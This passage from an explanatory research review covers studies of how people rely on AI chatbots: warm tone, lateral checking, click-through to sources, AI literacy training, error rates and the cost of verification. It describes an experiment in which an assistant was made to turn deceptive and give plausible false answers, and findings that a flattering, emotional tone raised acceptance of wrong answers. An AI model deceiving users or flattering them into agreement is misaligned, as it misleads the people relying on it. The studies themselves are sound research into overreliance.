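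The evidence on tone is stronger in one respect, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's tone. One group used a neutral chatbot, while the other got the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional language, starting with "Amazing question!" and ending with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. The warm tone didn't detectably change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds of their choosing the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.03).

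Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people agree more with whatever the chatbot says. The result needs replication, since it was one of many tests and the warm group's accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower. Few people seem to have noticed any influence. Only seven mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less.

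### Why did other AI tools seem to help more than websites?

Consulting other AI tools, including other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, predicted better answers, but visiting more websites did not. The table shows how the odds of a right answer changed when the number of pages visited rose by one standard deviation (about three ordinary pages or two AI pages per question). A figure of 1 means no difference.

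| Pages visited | All questions | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary websites | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| Other AI tools | 1.22 | 1.70 | 1.12 |

Only the 1.22 and the 1.70 are statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that users could check a chatbot with other AI tools, but these figures give little support to that idea. The association is strongest when the first chatbot was already right, and in that case a second tool could simply reassure a user who doubted it. When the first chatbot was wrong and a check would be most useful, the association could easily be due to chance.

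A further analysis separated differences between people from differences within the same person. People who generally consulted more AI tools got more answers right, but a given person did no better on the questions for which she consulted more of them than usual. If the extra tools had helped, she should have done better on those questions. People who use several AI tools may instead have done better because they are more careful or better at this sort of quiz.

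People may look for help most on the questions they find hardest, which would hide a real benefit from checking. This problem also applies to websites. Experiments can avoid it by adding or removing sources at random.

Another, simpler explanation for the poor result for websites is that the researchers chose questions with misleading search results. As with the elephants, the wrong options came from common mistakes in those results. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes answered Venezuela, and Wikipedia's list of very biodiverse countries also ranks Venezuela above Colombia. Another question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The right answer was 2009, when France did so. Estonia had given internet access a legal basis in 2000,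 but did not frame it as a human right.

People most often said they accepted an answer because several sources agreed on it. On these questions, a quick search could easily turn up a second source with the same error, much as searches for false news stories often turned up copies of them. The experiment therefore shows that a shallow search is poor protection against a widespread mistake, though websites may still be useful for checking more ordinary answers.

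### An assistant that turned deceptive

People sometimes skip a check even when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the United States and Britain about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. Each person got three rounds of three questions, for a total of 8,253 across the study, and each round came with three videos that contained the answers. The videos were less than a minute long for some people and one to five minutes long for others.

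A control group had only the videos. A second group also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos. A third group had an assistant that was just as helpful for two rounds but, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third.

People had good reason to rely on the helpful assistant. Without an assistant, those who skipped the relevant part of the video were 30 to 37 percentage points less accurate than those who watched it, but with the helpful one, the gap was only 5 to 8 points. As the rounds went on, more people asked the assistant and fewer watched the videos.

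When the assistant turned deceptive, accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where people had not watched the relevant part of the video. These made up 45% of the questions with short videos and 60% with long ones. Where people had watched the relevant part, accuracy was only five to nine points lower than in the control group. People chose whether to watch, and more careful people may have watched more often. But the right answer was in the video, so watching it probably explains much of the difference.

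The errors prompted some extra checking, unlike in the quiz. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of questions when it was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. More than 90% of the deceptive assistant's answers were wrong, so people had several chances to notice a problem, but about half of the long-video group took its answers without checking them against the video. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

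An assistant that is reliable for two rounds and then almost always wrong is more like a system with a sudden fault, or one that has been tampered with, than an ordinary chatbot that makes occasional errors. People who do surveys for pay may also be more eager than most to save time. The experiment gives reason to worry about how people treat a tool they have come to trust, but it can't measure how often they miss everyday mistakes.

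### Students who ignored good advice

The opposite mistake, underreliance, was more common in a field study of university students. In autumn 2023, a private US university replaced the human peers in some study sessions with ChatGPT-4 for half an hour. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students asked for help with quiz questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health.

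Students ignored correct and relevant help and then got the question wrong in 46 conversations, but they followed wrong or irrelevant help to a wrong answer in only 14. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely on AI too much. But ChatGPT made a factual error in only 56 of the 315 conversations, so the students had far fewer chances to follow bad advice than to ignore good advice. The table, calculated from the study's counts, accounts for this difference.

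| ChatGPT's help | Followed | Not followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 131 | 81 | 62% |
| Correct but irrelevant | 2 | 45 | 4% |
| Wrong | 30 | 26 | 54% |

Students rejected good help from ChatGPT 81 times and accepted wrong help 30 times. But they followed ChatGPT 54% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 62% when it was right and relevant, and that difference could be due to chance. So the students were cautious about ChatGPT in general but not clearly able to tell its good advice from its bad.

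These rates are rough. The AI model GPT-4o was used to label whether each answer was correct and whether the student followed it, and the researchers checked its labels against human experts' labels for fewer than 30 conversations. Students still got the quiz question right in 17 of the 30 conversations in which they followed wrong help, which suggests that some of the help was only partly wrong. The students were new to ChatGPT, and their habits may have changed since 2023.

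The students' most common problem, which occurred in 66 conversations, was that they followed correct help and still got the question wrong. Checking the chatbot's answers would not have solved this. One student got the right formula for the change in entropy, which divides heat by temperature, but divided by 20 instead of 293, presumably because they used degrees Celsius instead of kelvins. Looking up the formula would only have confirmed that it was right.

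### How often do people open the sources?

Records of people's everyday browsing show that they rarely open the sources of AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary shown at the top of many results pages. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The researchers checked clicks against only the first three cited sources and collected the summaries in April, so they may have missed some clicks on sources.

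The summaries themselves seem to cause part of this drop. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran a randomised experiment that, according to PPC Land, included 1,065 desktop Chrome users. Some saw Google's usual results, and others saw them without the AI summaries. The Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that clicks on ordinary results fell by about 39.8% where summaries appeared.

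People visit outside websites from ChatGPT less often than from Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside website from it during those ten months.

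Many of those sessions contained no links to click. People also use ChatGPT for drafting and calculation, and it answers some questions without searching the web. Search Engine Journal reports an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 1.3% of ChatGPT answers included a citation in June 2025, rising to 6.8% in May 2026. The share was below average for health and education. The 1.3% is hard to reconcile with visits from 5.4% of sessions, even if a session contains several answers, so the two sources probably measure different things.

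People seem to use few of the links that chatbots provide. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which one popular page got 4,238 clicks from 610,775 displays of its link, or about 0.7%. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, which gave them a clear reason to check the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. This evidence is weak because the first source relies on a leaked file and the second is a very small study.

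Researchers who use AI to find scientific evidence may be more willing to look at the sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 200,000 queries to two such tools. In the tool that writes reports with citations, the rate of clicks on the supporting evidence rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries. These users have a professional interest in the sources, and the tool shows them the relevant excerpt so they don't have to open the whole paper.

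Click records are also a poor measure of lateral reading. Someone who reads an answer, opens a new tab and searches for the claim has checked it without clicking on any of the chatbot's links. Nearly all the website visits in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues happened this way. About two-thirds of the participants visited an ordinary website at least once, but counting only link clicks would have made it look as if almost nobody checked.

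## Does training about AI reduce acceptance of its wrong answers?

AI literacy training teaches people how AI systems work and fail, and how to use and judge their output. It changes how people feel about and use chatbots, but there is little good evidence that it makes people accept fewer wrong answers. Few trials have randomly assigned people to training and then counted the wrong answers they accepted, and the results conflict. In one fairly large trial, people who had learned how to use an AI tool seemed to make more mistakes than people who had the tool without the training.

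### A four-minute lesson in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one of the simplest kinds of training, a text to read. They randomly assigned final-year Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or the same introduction followed by a lesson, which together took about four minutes in all. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles from a contest for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the solutions were wrong.

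The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and showed real mistakes, including a claim that the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson was a wrestler. It warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong and can fail at easy problems after solving hard ones. It advised students to ask the same question several times, to ask for the reasoning, and, when unsure, to check facts in other sources. The last tip has a weakness, because readers often have no reason to feel unsure about a fluent error.

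Students could catch the errors in the puzzle solutions by reading carefully. In one puzzle, four people are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT gave one person's age as 6 in its working. The students still accepted about half of the wrong solutions.

| Measure | Students who read the lesson (19) | Control students (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
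| Rejected a correct solution (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Trained students rejected an average of about 0.3 more of the four wrong solutions than control students did, but this reduction in overreliance was not statistically significant. They also rejected about 0.7 more of the four correct solutions, a statistically significant increase in underreliance.

The signal detection measures from the research on news headlines also work here. Applied to the shares of correct and wrong solutions that students accepted, they give these values for discrimination (d′):

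- Control students: z(0.809) − z(0.559) = 0.874 − 0.148, or about 0.73.
- Trained students: z(0.632) − z(0.487) = 0.337 + 0.033, or about 0.37.

The criterion, which rises when people accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong, was −0.51 for the control students and −0.15 for the trained ones. So the trained students were more reluctant to accept ChatGPT's help and seemed only half as good at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. These figures come from group averages, and calculating d′ for each student could give somewhat different results.

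### What 36 students can show

The apparent loss of discernment could easily be chance. Control students' acceptance rate was 25 percentage points higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones, compared with 14.5 points higher for trained students. The difference of 10.5 points has a margin of error of about 25 points, assuming that students' overreliance and underreliance are unrelated.

The trial is too small to show whether the lesson reduced overreliance. The 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but the interval includes a 27-point fall, which would be about half of the control group's overreliance. If the true effect were the seven-point fall they observed, a trial this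 small would detect it only about one time in ten. A trial would need about 500 students to detect it four times in five.

The reported p-value for overreliance, 0.236, also appears to be one-sided, while the one for underreliance is two-sided. A two-sided test of overreliance would give about 0.47, which would further weaken the evidence for any reduction but not change the conclusion.

The increase in underreliance is better supported, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points, but the answer format may have inflated it. Students first said whether they would use ChatGPT's solution. Those who said no then chose from four answers that did not include ChatGPT's. A student who said no because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself therefore counted as underreliant whenever ChatGPT was right, even if she reached the same answer. The lesson had just told students that ChatGPT makes mistakes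 in maths and logic, so it may have encouraged more of them to solve the puzzles themselves.

Rejecting a wrong solution didn't help students much either. In the 69 cases where they did, they then picked the right answer 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. To correct the error, these students had to be able to solve the puzzle, whereas someone checking a date can look up the right one.

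Two earlier trials of short texts had better results, as Puppart and Aru describe them. Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data, and the warning significantly reduced overreliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave people a five-minute AI literacy text, which reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

These trials used simulated AI systems, and people may trust a familiar chatbot more. Chiang and Yin's warning was also more specific than the Estonian lesson. People who know that a system does badly on unfamiliar data can be more careful with unfamiliar cases and keep relying on it for the rest. A general warning that ChatGPT can be wrong about almost anything doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt.

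### A two-hour workshop in France

Longer training with practice seems to change how pupils respond to poor answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Two days before the test, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop and 40 had not.

The workshop began with an explanation of how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. The pupils then discussed common problems in chatbot answers as a class and practised in small groups. Each group got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary. The practice tasks and the test covered different subjects.

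In the test, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils. These vague prompts tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. The pupils had the problems on paper, so they couldn't paste them into the chatbot.

| Outcome | Workshop | Control | Statistically significant? |
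|---|---|---|---|
| Used the vague prompt as it was | 51.5% | 66.7% | Yes |
| Used the good prompt as it was | 74.4% | 79.2% | No |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | Yes |
| Ability to tell good prompts from vague ones (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 | No |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | Yes |

The workshop group asked follow-up questions about twice as often, a large difference (d = 0.80). Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as better judgement. But final scores differed by only about one point.

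In the workshop group, follow-up questions were associated with final answers that scored about five points higher out of 20, but the control group showed no such link. Perhaps the workshop taught pupils to ask better questions. To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they can't check this.

The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The analysis also treated the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Another limitation is that 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, were absent from the test. The absences were due to end-of-year scheduling, but if the missing pupils were weaker or less interested than the others, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The researchers also excluded 19 pupils who did not finish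 all six problems.

A more basic problem is that vague answers are easier to spot and fix than fluent errors. A pupil who gets a generic answer can see that it doesn't address her problem and give the chatbot more information. When an answer is complete, specific and wrong, nothing prompts her to question it, and if she does, the chatbot may repeat the mistake. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left fact-checking against outside sources out of both the workshop and the test, so their results show that pupils can learn to manage a conversation with a chatbot, but not whether they can learn to verify its claims.

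### Consultants with instructions on prompting

Learning to use an AI tool well may even make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a set of videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

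About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4 well. The overview helped them slightly. Those who had it along with GPT-4 averaged 5.86 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.68 for those who had GPT-4 alone and 4.38 for those without AI.

The other 373 consultants had to advise the head of a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the notes changed how the figures should be read, and the researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if consultants simply gave it the material.

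| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Persuasiveness and coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The harm from having GPT-4 is clear, but the additional harm from the overview is less certain. The difference between the two AI groups was about 11 points (p = 0.082), with a 95% interval from about 23 points worse to one point better. The result also comes from a single task that the researchers designed to make a 2023 model fail, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen with current models.

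Still, this experiment offers little support for the idea that the overview protected anyone. The participants were highly educated and doing familiar work, and their performance could affect their bonuses. But Fabrizio Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The overview group finished about five minutes sooner than the group with GPT-4 alone, which is consistent with his description but doesn't prove that they checked less.

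The overview taught people how to use GPT-4 more effectively, not when to doubt it. Many AI courses teach both, and this experiment suggests a reason to evaluate them separately. Better prompting could raise people's confidence in the tool more than it raises the tool's accuracy.

GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations more convincing. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the memos for clarity and reasoning, and they rated consultants who had used AI higher, even among those who had picked the wrong brand. A manager reading one of these memos would face much the same problem as someone reading a chatbot answer directly.

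### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Even after long training, people can still accept wrong advice. A trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

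The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. It also had to include hands-on practice, according to the entry requirements in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

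Doctors who got only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group also earned a smaller share of the marks for the top diagnosis, 76.1% compared with 90.5%. That group's averages include the three patients for whom its advice was sound. If the errors affected only the other three cases, reasoning scores on those were about 28 points lower.

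The trial did not test whether AI literacy training works. Its registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), describes a plan to train every doctor and randomise only the errors. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial shows that substantial error can remain after 20 hours of training, but not how much the training prevented.

An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also had no untrained group. All 58 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had been taught about AI, and they completed a similar set of cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The paper presents this as support for educating doctors about AI, but the 29-point gap measures the benefit of having the model, not the benefit of the training.

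The model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so trained doctors seem to fail to use some good advice as well as accept some bad advice. Part of this gap could come from the marking scheme, which rewarded supporting and opposing evidence as well as the diagnosis, because a chatbot can list such evidence quickly.

Measures other than training can also help such doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reliability signals for each recommendation improved the scores of doctors who had already had AI training.

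### Lower trust, safer intentions and resistance to persuasion

Several larger trials found clearer effects but did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. One group saw an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions.

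For questions that would usually need a clinician's interpretation, the average was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For lower-risk questions, there was no detectable difference. This selectivity is encouraging because people did not decide to avoid ChatGPT altogether. A user who takes a risky question to a doctor also doesn't have to spot an error in ChatGPT's answer. But people who are worried about a symptom may not do what they intended, and the trial can't show whether they would judge an answer better if they did ask.

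The evidence on lower trust has a similar gap. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or cards about the risks of language models. Some cards were specific to health, and some also explained which model features cause the risks. Everyone then watched the same five simulated health conversations with a chatbot.

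The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information (d = −0.45), and the health-specific cards reduced it further. But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although the researchers had predicted they would be.

The cards increased confidence in deciding when to rely on AI among people who did better on two questions about it, but reduced that confidence among people who are less fond of analytical thinking. People who knew less about AI lost more trust in it but became no more confident in their decisions. They had started with more trust, so the loss may have been a useful correction, but it leaves them warier without a better way to decide when to rely on AI.

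*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active lesson called LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They choose the next word in a sentence, imitate example answers to questions, and pick whichever of two responses would earn the higher reward. They also see a score for how well they are learning and read short explanations of ideas such as hallucination. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI.

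Each person then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, give it money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it promoted. Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot asked (p = 0.045). The money was not real, though the researchers asked people to act as if it were.

Resisting persuasion and noticing a false statement are different skills. A request for money gives people a reason to be suspicious that a wrong date in a helpful answer usually doesn't. Players were also less likely to go along with the charity and the hotel chatbot, so the game may have made them generally harder to persuade. Players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible than the control group did, which Fan and colleagues see as a sign of discernment. But these ratings don't show that players could tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

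### Do people who know about AI overrate themselves?

Training could also backfire by making people overconfident. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people solved logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. The researchers offered participants extra pay for accurately estimating their own performance. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated their performance, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated it more.

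Without AI, the people who do worst on a test usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The pattern disappeared among people who used ChatGPT. This may be partly because ChatGPT gives weak and strong reasoners much the same help, which would narrow the differences in their actual scores. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often pasted in the problem and accepted the solution, so they had little basis for estimating their own scores.

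The finding about AI literacy is less worrying than it sounds, because the researchers did not train anyone, so the experiments don't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. Aalto University also describes the overconfident users as people who "considered themselves more AI literate". People who tend to rate themselves highly will do so both when judging their knowledge of AI and when estimating their test scores.

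Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested people's knowledge of language models with two questions. Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those who understood the models less trusted them more and were more confident about when to rely on them. Two questions are a crude test, and confidence about when to use a chatbot is not the same as an estimate of one's score. But the contrast suggests that thinking one knows about AI and actually knowing about it may have opposite effects.

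Other research links knowledge of AI to more caution. Puppart and Aru cite Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those "extremely familiar" with it. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less overreliance and less underreliance. Neither finding shows what effect a course would have, because people who already know a lot about AI probably differ from others in education and experience.

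Schools and employers should be careful about judging a course by how much people say they learned. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own understanding and habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. The Estonian students felt better informed after their lesson, but their decisions did not clearly improve.

### Does practice matter more than content?

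The table compares the main studies. In two of them, the researchers did not randomly assign people to training, and only two of the others included a count of wrong answers.

| Study | What people learned | Length | Exercises? | Training randomised? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works, its errors, prompting and checking | About 4 minutes | No | Yes | No clear change in overreliance, more underreliance |
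| Clerc and colleagues | How models fail, prompting and judging answers | 2 hours | Yes | No | More follow-up questions, slightly better scores |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | How to prompt GPT-4 | Short videos and documents | None described | Yes | Probably more wrong recommendations |
| Qazi and colleagues | What models can do, prompting and critical evaluation | 20 hours | Yes | No, all were trained | Flawed advice still lowered scores |
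| Australian health trial | Which health questions to ask ChatGPT | Brief | No | Yes | Less intention to ask riskier questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Risks of chatbots and their causes | A set of cards | No | Yes | Less trust, no more confidence about when to rely on AI |
| Fan and colleagues | How developers train a model | About 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | Less persuasion by a chatbot |

At first glance, practice looks promising. The pupils who tried out prompts and the adults who played the game changed their behavior, while the Estonian students who only read a text became more doubtful but did not clearly make better decisions. Similarly, in the long-term trials in Uganda, children who did exercises kept more of what they had learned than parents who listened to a podcast.

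Knowledge alone may not be what changes behaviour. In the LLMimic trial, players rated their AI literacy higher than the control group did, but this difference did not explain why they were harder to persuade. Fan and colleagues found no support for lower trust as the explanation either. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, though, so real understanding may have mattered more than this analysis could detect.

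But practice can't account for all the results. As Puppart and Aru describe them, the texts in the two earlier trials reduced overreliance without any exercises. The doctors had far more practice than anyone else and still followed bad advice. The LLMimic players differed from their control group in content as well as practice. The players learned how a model is trained and persuades people, while the control group learned about the history of AI. No trial in the table gave two groups the same content but exercises to only one.

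It may matter more whether the practice matches the mistake people need to avoid. The French pupils practised repairing poor answers and then asked more follow-up questions. The consultants learned to use GPT-4 more effectively, then worked faster and wrote more persuasive memos, even when their answers were wrong. The Estonian students learned that ChatGPT makes many kinds of mistake and became less willing to use its solutions, including the correct ones.

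This explanation comes after the fact and rests on a few very different studies, but it fits the classroom trials of lateral reading, in which students improved most at the searching they had practised. If it is right, trainees would have to practise the whole task of catching a fluent error. They would work through believable answers, some right and some wrong in one detail, choose which claims to check, look them up elsewhere, and find out afterwards which errors they had missed and which correct claims they had rejected.

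## How many errors can users catch by checking, and at what cost?

Checking catches few errors unless people check most of what they read. Users can only find errors in the answers they check, and they miss some of those. A user who checks one answer in five and finds 70% of the errors in those answers still acts on 86% of all the errors. Halving the chatbot's error rate would help this user much more than checking twice as many answers. Radiologists and lawyers, who have more knowledge and stronger reasons to check than most users, also fail to catch many errors.

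### How often are chatbots wrong now?

Error rates depend heavily on the question and on what counts as an error. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, from November 2026, reports on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Claude's developer, Anthropic, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

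*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 and found a similar rate. Researchers asked the models, with web search switched on, 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states. In English, 12% of the answers were wrong or outdated. For example, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. Another 16% got the main point right but were unclear or left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

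GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate English answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. Every model did worse in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once. They chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

Other tests cover different questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes Forum AI's test of four chatbots, and the website AIgazine reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.2, an older model. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) covers a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union on news questions, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) covers 2025 research on specialist legal research tools.

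| Questions | Source | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics, October 2026 | NPR | Wrong or outdated | 14% |
| Voting in ten states, in English, June 2026 | de la Fuente and colleagues | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| The same questions in Spanish | de la Fuente and colleagues | Wrong or outdated | 18% |
| Elections, reported May 2026 | Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
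| Prompts resembling real ChatGPT use, GPT-5.2 | AIgazine | At least one major error | 5.8% |
| News, 2025 | Above the Law | Misrepresented the news | 45% |
| Legal research with specialist tools, 2025 | UNC Law Library | Hallucinated | 17% to 33% |

Some of the variation comes from whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's individual claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers had a major error. If errors are independent, an answer with n claims has at least one error with probability 1 − 0.992ⁿ, which reaches 5.8% at about seven claims.

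The remaining errors tend to be in the details. When de la Fuente and colleagues put false or misleading claims about elections into their questions, no model endorsed them more than 4% of the time. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 factual and civic questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate and none repeated the main misinformation on the sensitive topics. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. Users who have learned to be wary of conspiracy theories would have little reason to question these answers.

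Users also can't save much time by skipping answers with nothing to check. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate by Joko and colleagues (2025) that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. Most of those claims will be true, but users have to decide which ones to look up before they know which are true.

### What checking achieves and what it costs

Two formulas give a rough idea of the trade-off:

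- Errors acted on = N × e × (1 − v × d)
- Minutes spent = N × v × t

A user gets N answers, and a share e of them are wrong. She checks a share v of the answers, spends t minutes on each check, and finds the error in a share d of the wrong answers she checks. She catches a share v × d of all the errors.

Suppose a user gets 100 answers, five of which are wrong. She checks 20 answers, spending three minutes on each, and finds 70% of the errors in the answers she checks. On average, those 20 answers include one of the five wrong ones, so in an hour of checking she catches 0.7 errors and still acts on the other 4.3.

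Checking can also lead her to drop correct answers, for instance when a search turns up an outdated page. If she wrongly rejects a share w of the correct answers she checks, she drops N × (1 − e) × v × w correct answers. The table uses a w of 5%. All these inputs are illustrative rather than measured.

| Scenario | Errors acted on | Minutes spent | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, 20% checked | 4.3 | 60 | 0.95 |
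| Twice as much checking | 3.6 | 120 | 1.9 |
| Half the error rate | 2.15 | 60 | 0.98 |
| Every answer checked | 1.5 | 300 | 4.75 |

If the user doubles her checking, she spends an extra hour and prevents 0.7 more errors, while halving the AI's error rate prevents 2.15 and takes her no extra time. To reach 2.15 errors by checking alone, she would have to check 81 of the 100 answers, which would take about four hours.

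She also drops more correct answers than wrong ones in every scenario, because at least 19 in 20 of the answers she checks are right. With a 5% error rate, this happens whenever w is above about 3.7%. The Estonian students who judged ChatGPT's puzzle solutions rejected 19% to 37% of the correct ones, although looking up a fact should be easier than judging a solution. The two numbers shouldn't simply be added together, because dropping a correct answer often does less harm than acting on a wrong one. The user may only have to ask again.

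The 70% is a guess and may be too high. Few of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured verification directly. After their lessons, just over half of the college students who left the climate website correctly questioned its credibility. If d were 50%, the user in the first scenario would act on 4.5 errors instead of 4.3.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that she can vote by post but leaves out the deadline for requesting a ballot. If she looks up the claim, she will find it is true, and she will discover the deadline only if she happens to read further.

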